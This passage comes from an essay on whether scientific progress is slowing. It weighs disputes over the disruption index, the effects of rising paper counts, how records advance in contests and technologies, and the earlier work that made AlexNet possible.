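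Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point to a different problem. The index divides by a total that includes later papers citing a work's sources but not the work itself. Longer reference lists increase the number of these papers, which pushes scores towards zero. If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite it together with its sources and 120 cite only the sources, the score is 0.2. If the 120 rises to 720, the score falls to 0.05. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

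Petersen and colleagues tested this by simulating two citation networks that were statistically identical for the first 107 periods. The average score declined in both. When they then stopped reference lists from growing in one network, its decline reversed. They also compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with longer online-only articles that it accepted in the same way. The longer articles had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the ordinary ones, and their scores were slightly closer to zero.

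In a further analysis of 7.8 million articles, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015. The rise isn't very reassuring, because they consider changes of this size to be no larger than noise. Their articles also start in 1995, long after the steepest part of the decline that Park reported.

### How much of the decline is left?

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to Holst's team that its main database contained at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, letters and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and several series of children's books. These have no references because their authors didn't cite anything. Park's team had excluded such material. It also searched the database used for the 2023 study for Holst's sample of papers with missing references. It found only 48 of them, and 45 had their references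 properly recorded.

Park and colleagues then removed every work without references from the critics' database. Average disruptiveness still fell, by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. That change was larger than the shift towards citing older papers (13.21 points) but smaller than the growth in team size (27.96). They also ran the critics' statistical model on the original data, and the predicted score fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

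This is good evidence that some decline remains, but it's much smaller than the one Park first reported. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original drop in the physical sciences, from 0.36 to zero, though the model also adjusts for other changes in citation. Percentiles can also make a small change look large. Most papers score close to zero, as Petersen and colleagues had pointed out about an earlier study, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others.

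Removing papers without references doesn't correct for longer reference lists. Park's team partly addresses this problem, since it also found a decline with a version of the index that ignores later papers citing only a paper's sources and not the paper itself. Petersen's team thinks longer lists can explain that decline too. A separate study of 463,000 physics papers, listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), used a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references and still found a decline from about 1960.

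*Nature* published versions of Holst's critique and Park's reply on August 12, 2026. The critique's title was now more cautious, saying that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, Holst's colleague at the Brussels university VUB, said in a university statement that almost the entire decline disappears, though he added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking (VUB, 2026). INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said the decline is still large and that more than 100 independent studies have found a decline. According to The Economist, the two teams also disagree about whether Holst's team correctly reconstructed Park's original data, which are not openly available.

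Disruptiveness has probably fallen, but by much less than the 2023 graphs suggest. It is still unclear how much of the remaining fall comes from longer reference lists.

### Can the average fall without fewer breakthroughs?

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 10 of them highly disruptive, and later publishes 10,000 a year, 20 of them highly disruptive. The average disruption score could easily fall even though the number of highly disruptive papers doubled. In the 2023 data, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously.

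If the count is right, thousands of extra papers didn't bring more highly disruptive ones. But the extra papers may have kept the number from falling, if problems were getting harder. And if longer reference lists pushed scores down, a paper had to be more disruptive in 2010 than in 1950 to reach the same score, so the number of highly disruptive papers could have risen even though the count stayed constant.

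Park and colleagues consider whether science can absorb only a fixed number of highly disruptive works. They also note that the fields producing these works changed greatly over time, and they think this suggests that funders may be able to influence how many there are.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that scientific progress has not kept pace with the number of papers. They write that the number published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure of progress was flat or falling. For example, researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that each researcher contributes less than before to progress in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

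Narayanan and Kapoor give plate tectonics as an example of a real advance. Geologists once explained mountains by the cooling of the earth, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that no number of papers within that framework would have achieved as much as the new theory did. That may be true, but geologists also needed measurements of the sea floor, which came half a century after Wegener proposed that continents move.

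Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies, funders and policymakers are trying to speed up the production of research when the bottleneck is elsewhere, which they compare to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They concede that progress has clearly slowed only relative to the number of papers and researchers, and that the total rate of progress is harder to judge. The relative slowdown supports diminishing returns, but showing that extra papers slow science down would also require explaining how they get in the way of good ones.

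### How a flood of papers could bury new ideas

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, offer two explanations. The first is that overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to famous ones. Authors therefore learn to present their work as an extension of something well known, and an idea that can't be presented this way is harder to publish.

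The second explanation is that a new idea needs time to pass from reader to reader, and in a very busy field other new ideas draw those readers away. A sandpile behaves similarly. When sand falls one grain at a time, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when it falls quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far.

To test this, they examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, and the least-cited half's share had dropped from 43.7% to just over 20%.

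The ranking of the most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the rankings of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Some of this difference could arise because small citation counts vary proportionally more by chance. A paper with an expected ten citations a year might easily get seven or 13, but one with an expected 1,000 will usually get within a few percent of that.

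Papers that became famous also did so faster in large fields. In small fields, a paper that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there, as readers gradually found it. In the largest fields, it typically took less than a year. Chu and Evans infer that if a paper in a large field doesn't attract attention immediately, it probably never will.

They also found that a smaller share of papers in large fields is disruptive. The last column below multiplies that share by the number of papers:

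| Papers in the field that year | Share with a score above zero | Share in the top 5% of all papers for disruption | Number in that top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

So a field with 100 times as many papers had about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If these estimates are right, extra papers bring sharply diminishing returns, but they don't reduce the number of disruptive papers. The figures are rough, because a score of 0.0256 was enough to reach the top 5% and the index has the problems Park's critics describe.

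Chu and Evans acknowledge that something other than field size could be responsible. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they suggest that a young field may try several approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, a stable set of famous papers would be a cause of growth and a sign of success. They found that field size matters even after they allow for the passage of time, but that doesn't show whether the growth or the stable set of papers came first.

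Stable citations don't prove that ideas have stopped changing, either. In molecular biology, a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring protein has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call the field stagnant.

The 2023 study of disruption also complicates their argument. Park and colleagues found that papers became more disruptive as a field accumulated more papers, although patents became less so. The two results can both be true if a large body of knowledge helps researchers but too many new papers in one year overwhelm them.

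Chu and Evans would like universities to reward fewer, deeper papers and the most prestigious journals to reserve space for unfamiliar ideas. They don't recommend simply limiting the number of papers, because they fear that researchers with fewer chances to publish would choose safer work.

### The case for publishing more

American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* (2025) argues that scientists should keep publishing many papers because each is another chance at an important result, and nobody knows beforehand which results will matter. For example, studies of Gila monster venom in the 1990s helped lead to today's GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. The essay also cites Roberta Sinatra's finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from first to last.

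The comparison works for new studies, but not for slicing one study into several papers. A scientist who divides one experiment among four papers is no more likely to discover something than if they had published it in one. Sinatra's finding also concerns when the best paper appears in a career. It doesn't show that someone who wrote twice as many papers would produce a better one.

More publishing can also help scientists correct mistakes. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence of extrasensory perception, and later studies failed to reproduce it. Those replications were incremental, but they were useful because they corrected a false result. American Scientist adds that junior researchers need chances to publish, and that laboratories get better at difficult measurements by repeating them. It accepts that repeating a well-established result has little value.

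These are mostly arguments for doing more research or training more people. They support publishing a small result as its own paper only when other researchers need that result, as they do with a failed replication.

The essay's most important evidence is Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière's finding that individual scientists' publication rate has not meaningfully increased over the past century. If they are right, the literature has grown mainly because there are more scientists, and the few extremely productive authors are not typical. But their study appeared in 2016, before AI tools made papers much easier to write and monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years.

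### Do weak papers do any harm?

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni offers a different defence on his blog, Experimental History. He distinguishes weak-link problems, in which the worst cases determine the result, from strong-link problems, in which the best ones do. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous meal can kill. Music is a strong-link problem because people can listen to what they like and ignore the rest. Mastroianni thinks science is also a strong-link problem, because good theories survive in the long run and bad ones disappear.

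He mainly objects to gatekeeping. He says that reviewers together spend about 15,000 years of work each year trying to keep out bad research, and that they also reject the novel and risky work that matters most. On this view, publishing a hundred weak papers is better than rejecting one great one.

One of Mastroianni's readers objected that average quality matters too, because doctors and other professionals use ordinary studies to make decisions. The reader's friend, a doctor, complained that the research behind some very common drugs is weak despite hundreds of papers about them. Mastroianni's argument is about large leaps in understanding, so it doesn't cover this everyday use of science.

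Even for breakthroughs, the argument assumes that people can ignore weak papers with little effort. A listener can reject a song within seconds, but a scientist may need hours to discover that a paper is wrong. Mastroianni admits that bad ideas can waste time and resources for a while. If journals stopped reviewing papers, reviewers would save the 15,000 years they spend on it, but readers would have to sort more of the papers themselves. They would probably rely more on famous names and citation counts, the shortcuts that worry Chu and Evans.

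How much attention each paper gets depends on where the extra papers come from. Suppose 1,000 scientists each write one paper a year and read 100. An average paper then has 100 readers. If every scientist starts writing ten papers a year and still reads 100, an average paper has only ten readers. But if there are ten times as many scientists, each still writing one paper and reading 100, an average paper has 100 readers again. Each scientist now reads 1% of the field's papers instead of 10%, but a good paper still has as many chances to be noticed.

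Reviewing works the same way. A new scientist who writes one paper can also review other people's, but splitting one study into four papers adds work for reviewers without adding any reviewers. Mastroianni's defense of odd or risky studies is therefore stronger than a defense of every small paper would be. AI tools could eventually reduce the work of sorting papers, but so far they have also increased the number to sort.

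### Do grants push researchers towards safe projects?

Small papers might also do harm indirectly, if universities and funders count them and scientists choose projects that reliably produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers concentrate too heavily, and increasingly, on molecules already known to be important. Experiments on these molecules are more likely to lead to a paper but less likely to lead to a breakthrough.

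Several Nobel laureates think the present system would have shut them out. Peter Higgs, who predicted the particle named after him, said that no university would hire him today because he wouldn't seem productive enough. The biologist Sydney Brenner said much the same about Frederick Sanger, who won two Nobel Prizes. According to the account quoted in Experimental History, Sanger published little of importance between his work on insulin in 1952 and his first paper on RNA sequencing in 1967, and there was another long gap before his work on DNA sequencing in 1977.

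These stories show that a great scientist can have long unproductive periods, but they come only from people who succeeded. Nobody collects similar stories from scientists who spent 15 years on a bold idea and found nothing, and a funder would need to know how common each outcome is. Scientists can also face pressure to avoid safe work, as Meyer's colleagues did when their proposal was rejected because it seemed certain to succeed.

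A comparison of funding schemes is better evidence. *Incentives and creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Howard Hughes tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more specific goals. The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research.

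Park and colleagues cite this study when they recommend longer awards that support a scientist's career instead of a single project. American Scientist, which argues for more papers, also praises the institute for giving its scientists time to be creative. So people who disagree about how much scientists should publish can still agree that some scientists need long periods without pressure to publish.

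The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, however, and it may have spotted promise that their earlier records didn't show. It also changed several things at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a longer grant from that of more freedom. A funder could test the effect of grant length by assigning equally strong applicants by lottery to three or seven years of support, with the same annual budget and the same freedom to change direction.

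## Do measured records advance steadily or in jumps?

Citations show how much attention a result received, but not whether it improved anything. Some fields have a more direct measure of improvement, such as a program's accuracy or the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. By tracking the record, or best result so far, on such a measure, researchers can see whether a field improves in small, steady steps or stands still for long periods between jumps.

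Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine settings:

| Setting | Source | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | Reaxys | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| Artificial intelligence | Papers with Code | 385 | 10,439 |
| Computational biomedicine | DREAM Challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
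| Data science contests | Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| Data science contests | TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests | MATLAB | 19 | 45,914 |
| Motor racing | Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel-building experiments | Two laboratory studies | 56 | 1,400 |

A task might be a single contest, racing circuit or family of superconductors. About 85% of the attempts come from Kaggle, but Yin and Wang found the same patterns in the other eight datasets.

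### How many records would chance produce?

Suppose that nobody learns from anyone else, so that each attempt is like an independent draw from the same hat. After *n* attempts, each of them is equally likely to be the best so far. The chance that the latest one is the best, and therefore a record, is 1/*n*. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds up these chances to get the average number of records:

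$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

For 1,000 attempts this gives about 7.5 records, and for a million it gives about 14.4, so the first thousand attempts produce more records than the next 999,000. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) points out that the result doesn't depend on how good or how varied the attempts are. The records are also independent of each other, according to *Records in a changing world*, so a record on the 500th attempt doesn't change the chance of one on the 501st.

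At the other extreme, every attempt might start from the best existing solution and have the same chance of improving it, however good it already is. If that chance were 5%, 1,000 attempts would give about 50 records and a million would give about 50,000.

### Long waits and clusters

In all nine settings, Yin and Wang found that the number of records grew faster than the logarithm in the formula above but more slowly than the number of attempts. People set more records than random draws would have produced, but records became rarer as the attempts went on.

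Most waits between records were short, but a few were extremely long, and those few contained most of the attempts. This pattern alone is weak evidence about how people innovate, because independent draws produce long waits too.

The records also came in clusters. Several records in quick succession were usually followed by more, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one. As a result, similar tasks ended up with very different totals. If tasks averaged 100 records each and the records were independent, nearly all tasks would have between 80 and 120. The actual spread between tasks was wider, growing roughly in proportion to the average. Yin and Wang conclude that records are fairly predictable in the short run but unpredictable in the long run.

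Some of this clustering could come from differences in difficulty. If half the contests on a site are easy and half are hard, a contest that has had a long wait between records is probably a hard one and will probably have another long wait, even if no record affects the timing of the next.

### A model of resets and refinements

Yin and Wang think earlier models failed because they treated all attempts alike. In their model, a solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. Some attempts are radical and replace every component with a new random version. The rest are incremental. They start from the best existing solution and try new random versions of one component until one is better than the old. Then the search moves on to the next component.

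This rule alone produces clusters of records. The first new version of a component has a one-in-two chance of beating the existing one. If it fails, the next has a one-in-three chance, and the one after that one in four, because each has to beat all the versions before it. After a success, the search moves to a fresh component, where the chance is one in two again. So records tend to come soon after other records, and after 50 failed attempts to improve a component, the next attempt will probably fail too.

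It also explains how incremental attempts can supply most of the records even though most attempts achieve nothing. The chance that a component takes at least *w* attempts to improve is 1/*w*. Out of 100 improvements, about 90 therefore take fewer than ten attempts each, for a total of only about 190. Nine take between ten and 99 attempts each, for a total of about 230, and the last takes at least 100. The ten slowest improvements together take more than 60% of the attempts.

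The average wait, counting only waits of up to *n* attempts, is about $\ln n$, so *n* incremental attempts produce about $n/\ln n$ records. For 1,000 attempts that is about 145, compared with 7.5 from independent draws. If only a share $p_i$ of the attempts is incremental, the model gives

$$p_i\,\frac{n}{\ln n} + (1-p_i)\ln n$$

With half the attempts incremental, this comes to about 72 incremental records and three or four radical ones. (These figures are approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms.)

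Yin and Wang emphasise that the model's main predictions don't depend on the mix of radical and incremental attempts. This is true of the shape of the curves, provided that some attempts are incremental, but not of the number of records, which falls to about 21 if only a tenth of the attempts are incremental. Since almost any mix fits the observed patterns, we can't use them to infer how much of the work in a field was radical.

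Other processes could produce similar patterns. In a random walk, each attempt is the previous one plus a random change for better or worse. According to *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes*, when an attempt in such a walk sets a record, there is an even chance that the next one will too. A walk of 1,000 steps sets about 36 records on average, also between the two extremes. A random walk poorly describes a contest in which people copy the leader, but its records cluster even without radical attempts.

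Yin and Wang also assume that radical attempts vary more in quality than all the refinements put together, so refinements hardly raise the standard that the next radical attempt has to beat. This simplifies the mathematics, but the model cannot show that radical steps are larger, because Yin and Wang assumed it.

### What did the contestants change?

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, examined the code of 47,967 entries to 19 programming contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012. These appear to be the contests that Yin and Wang used. Participants had a week to write a program for a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so there was always room to improve. Once an entry had a score, anyone could see its code and copy it.

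Miu and colleagues measured how many lines each entry shared with the current leader. They called very similar entries tweaks and very different ones leaps. About 2,400 of the roughly 41,000 entries in this comparison took the lead, an average of 126 per contest. If the entries had been independent draws, about eight per contest would have done so.

Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among those that set a record. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to set one. Successful leaps improved the score by an average of 0.0033 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.0003 for successful tweaks. Multiplying these gains by the number of successes suggests that tweaks supplied about 94% of the records but only about 60% of the total improvement. The 60% figure is rough because gains varied enormously and the published average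 for tweaks has only one significant digit.

These contests support the idea that small steps produce much of the progress, and they also show why counting records exaggerates the share. They fit the model less well on radical attempts, which in the model take nothing from earlier work. Successful leaps in the contests drew on three recent entries on average, compared with two for successful tweaks, so leaps often put old code to a new use. This reuse of other people's code is some evidence for the dependence claim, although the code could come from a few excellent entries.

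### Does sharing unfinished work produce more records?

If most records come from refinements, people should set more records when everyone can see the best solution so far. Yin and Wang tested this with the same programming contests. In the early contests, participants could see each other's code from the start. From 2004, the organisers kept entries private for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared those two days with the first two days of the earlier contests, and with the open phase that followed. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same length of time.

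This is unusually direct evidence about sharing small results, because the participants and the type of problem were similar. But Miu and colleagues report that the phases also differed in feedback. On the first day of the later contests, participants didn't learn the scores of their own entries, and on the second day they learned only how they ranked. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from participants not knowing their scores, rather than from not seeing each other's code.

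A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) divided 733 people into three groups and gave them two weeks to write a program for comparing genetic sequences. Members of one group could see and reuse each other's unfinished solutions. Members of the second could not see each other's solutions until the end, and the third group worked under a mix of the two rules.

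| | Shared throughout | Mixed | Shared only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Different approaches tried | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Median score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

The group that shared throughout got the best result from less than a third as many submissions. Its active members reported working 10.0 hours on average, against 14.1 in the group that shared at the end. They concentrated on the approaches that were already doing well, and almost all of them studied other people's solutions. But fewer people took part, probably because rivals could take advantage of their work, and they tried fewer approaches. If the best approach had been one that nobody thought promising at first, the other group would have been more likely to find it.

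Boudreau and Lakhani ran each condition only once, because they wanted groups large enough to behave like a real population of innovators. They warn that sharing early won't always give better results. They are more confident that early sharing involves a trade-off, in which people reuse more of each other's work but explore less widely and have less incentive to contribute.

Both studies support sharing intermediate results when others can use them immediately. A contest entry comes with working code and, in the open phases, a score on the same scale as every other entry, much like the monthly figures in *Lean's Engine Reporter*. A typical short paper has neither, so the 2.3 figure isn't an estimate of how much science would gain from more short papers.

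Yin and Wang also looked at contests where solutions stayed private. The current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made. They attribute this gap to the holder's access to the best solution. The holder may also be the strongest competitor, which would produce a gap even if everyone could see the code.

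### How large are the steps?

Yin and Wang give a tiny improvement the same weight as a huge one. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured the size of gains instead in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), using 1.74 million listings of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level reached by the best 1% of products released each year. They counted an advance when that level improved on its previous best by more than about 26%.

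Of 63 bursts of advance, 49 lasted a single year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. So the best components mostly improved in jumps. But M'Hamdi and Jeong chose periods that began with a large gain, which makes the first year look more important than it would in a typical period. Yearly data can also make a quick series of small improvements look like one jump. If manufacturers released a new chip every three months, each 6% faster than the last, yearly data would show a single gain of about 26%.

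They also tested whether data on the rest of the market could help predict the next advance. For 204 capabilities, they added 20 indicators, including the number of manufacturers and the spread of products on sale, to a forecast based only on past advances. The forecasts got worse, so the state of the wider market, at least as measured by these indicators, apparently doesn't help predict when the best products will improve.

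### Measuring jumps in years

Whether progress looks steady also depends on whether one counts attempts or years. If attempts are independent draws, every tenfold increase in their total number adds about 2.3 records on average. If the total grows tenfold each decade, records will arrive at a steady average rate per decade, even though each new attempt is less likely than the last to set one.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures jumps in years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, a discontinuity is the number of years by which an advance came ahead of the earlier trend:

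$$\frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

Suppose a measure was rising by two units a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the old rate had been 20 units a year, the same gain would be a discontinuity of only five years. Large discontinuities are therefore easiest to find where progress used to be slow. For exponential trends, the researchers compare percentage growth in the same way.

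They examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than 100 years. Many of these were in trends so short or erratic that a departure from them was hardly surprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
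| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
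| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These numbers can change a great deal with the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster and faster, as the warships used for comparison had.

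The sample is also biased towards jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then chose cases partly because a jump seemed likely. In 32% of the trends, they found at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress at the previous rate. They treat that share as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

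Even so, these very large jumps supplied only 14% of the total progress in a trend on average. The other 86% came from everything else, including smaller and less certain jumps. In a sample selected for abrupt change, most measured progress therefore came without a clear leap of a century or more. (Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and error rates in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, had a discontinuity of even ten years.)

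### Jumps that came from steady progress

A jump on a graph doesn't always require a new idea. Grace's best example is transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the record all at once.

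The missile is a similar case. An unpowered object has to start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace argues that someone following the steady progress of rockets could have predicted the jump. These cases fit the strongest version of the dependence claim, that an advance has to wait until a particular part is good enough.

Other jumps had different causes. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to be enormous mainly because he wanted an enormous ship, and it lost money for years. Nuclear weapons depended on a newly discovered physical process and a wartime project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The 1987 superconductor followed the 1986 discovery of a surprising new class of materials. The 1986 paper opened up the field and led to a Nobel Prize, but a search for only the largest jump would miss it, because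 it was only 26 years ahead of the trend and the 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead.

Whether a record jumps also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were far ahead of earlier explosives in energy per weight but not clearly ahead in cost. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features, such as ship size, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. These features are often not what people mainly want from a product, so a sudden decision to pursue one can produce a jump without much new knowledge.

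Jumps also tended to come with faster progress afterwards. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest superconducting temperature, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Yin and Wang's model roughly predicts this pattern, since a new design gives people many components to refine. But Grace describes the link between jumps and faster progress as a quick observation that needs checking.

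### What came before famous advances

Drawing on the same research, Korzekwa (2022) reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that famous advances often followed less famous ones. Sometimes the earlier advance had improved the measure so much that the famous one no longer looked like a jump. Before the laser of 1960, for example, engineers had developed bright electrical discharge lamps and then the argon flash, which uses an explosion to produce intense light. Penicillin arrived when treatments for infection were already improving quickly.

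This supports the dependence claim less than it seems to. Korzekwa notes that earlier advances may not have led directly to later ones, and doesn't say that the laser was developed from the argon flash. Earlier and later advances may have had a common cause, such as a war that made governments spend more on explosives of every kind. Technology was also accelerating generally from about 1700, so almost any later advance would have followed unusually rapid progress. Korzekwa sees about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns in the essay is mostly wrong.

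Korzekwa's examples also fit Mokyr's point that radical inventions usually start out inefficient. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Improvement then came quickly. The highest available light intensity doubled about every ten years before 1945, but after the laser it doubled every six months for more than 15 years.

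Yin and Wang's model leaves out these slow starts because people in it refine only the current best solution. They would have dropped steamships after the first slow crossing. Something like this may have happened in the programming contests. Miu and colleagues say participants tended to neglect new approaches that didn't take the lead immediately.

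## What had to exist before deep learning worked?

AlexNet is the usual example of a breakthrough in deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the main object in a photograph, and won by a wide margin. Hardly any of its main parts were new. Whether that supports the argument for small papers depends on where the parts came from and what would have happened without them.

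### How large was the jump?

Each year, contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. A program then had five guesses for each new photograph, and it made an error if none of them matched the label. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives these error rates for programs trained only on the contest's own photographs:

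| Year | Winner | Error | Runner-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox and partner | 25.8% | Amsterdam and Trento | 31.0% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Singapore | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Oxford | 7.3% |

(AlexNet's error was 15.3% with extra training photographs, and people often quote that figure instead.)

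The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so results from the first three years aren't perfectly comparable. But *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, also reports AlexNet's error rate on the 2010 photographs. It was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the best entry in the 2010 contest and 25.7% for the best result published between the contest and AlexNet.

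AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate, measured in percentage points. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%, and two scales that allow for this give four and six years. These estimates are uncertain because the earlier trend consists of only two contests.

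The effect on the field was much larger than six years suggests. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the ImageNet competition had no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and only one, AlexNet, in 2012, but nearly all entries used deep learning by 2014. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network called ResNet had an error rate of 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person.

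The Tokyo team was still improving with older methods, cutting its error from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012. But it was only catching up with the leaders, and the best result from older methods was no better in 2012 than in 2011.

### Six ingredients

| Ingredient | Who and when | Size when published |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Several groups independently, 1960s to 1980s | Large in the 1980s, after earlier versions drew little notice |
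| Convolutional networks | Kunihiko Fukushima, around 1980; Yann LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | Large as an idea, small in its effect on computer vision |
| Graphics processors | Chip companies, from the 1970s; neural network researchers, from 2004 | A large industry, but a minor topic in AI research |
| ImageNet | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, 2009 | Huge in effort, with little attention at first |
| Rectified linear units | Vinod Nair and Hinton, 2010 | A small change to one formula |
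| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues, July 2012 | A simple idea, only months old at the time of the contest |

**Backpropagation** is the calculation that makes training practical. It works backwards through the layers from the network's error to find how a small change in each internal number would have affected that error. The computer can then adjust millions of numbers at once instead of testing them one by one. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, although the best-known paper appeared in 1986. Researchers were excited at first, but networks with many layers were very hard to train, and many people gave up on them.

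A **convolutional network** slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. Each filter gives a high output wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine edges into larger shapes. Because the network reuses each filter at every position, it has far fewer numbers to learn. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 363 numbers each, about 35,000 in total. It would need about 44 billion if every output had a separate connection to every input. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) traces the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on cells in the visual system, and to Fukushima's Neocognitron, an early network that imitated those cells. In 1989 LeCun's group trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

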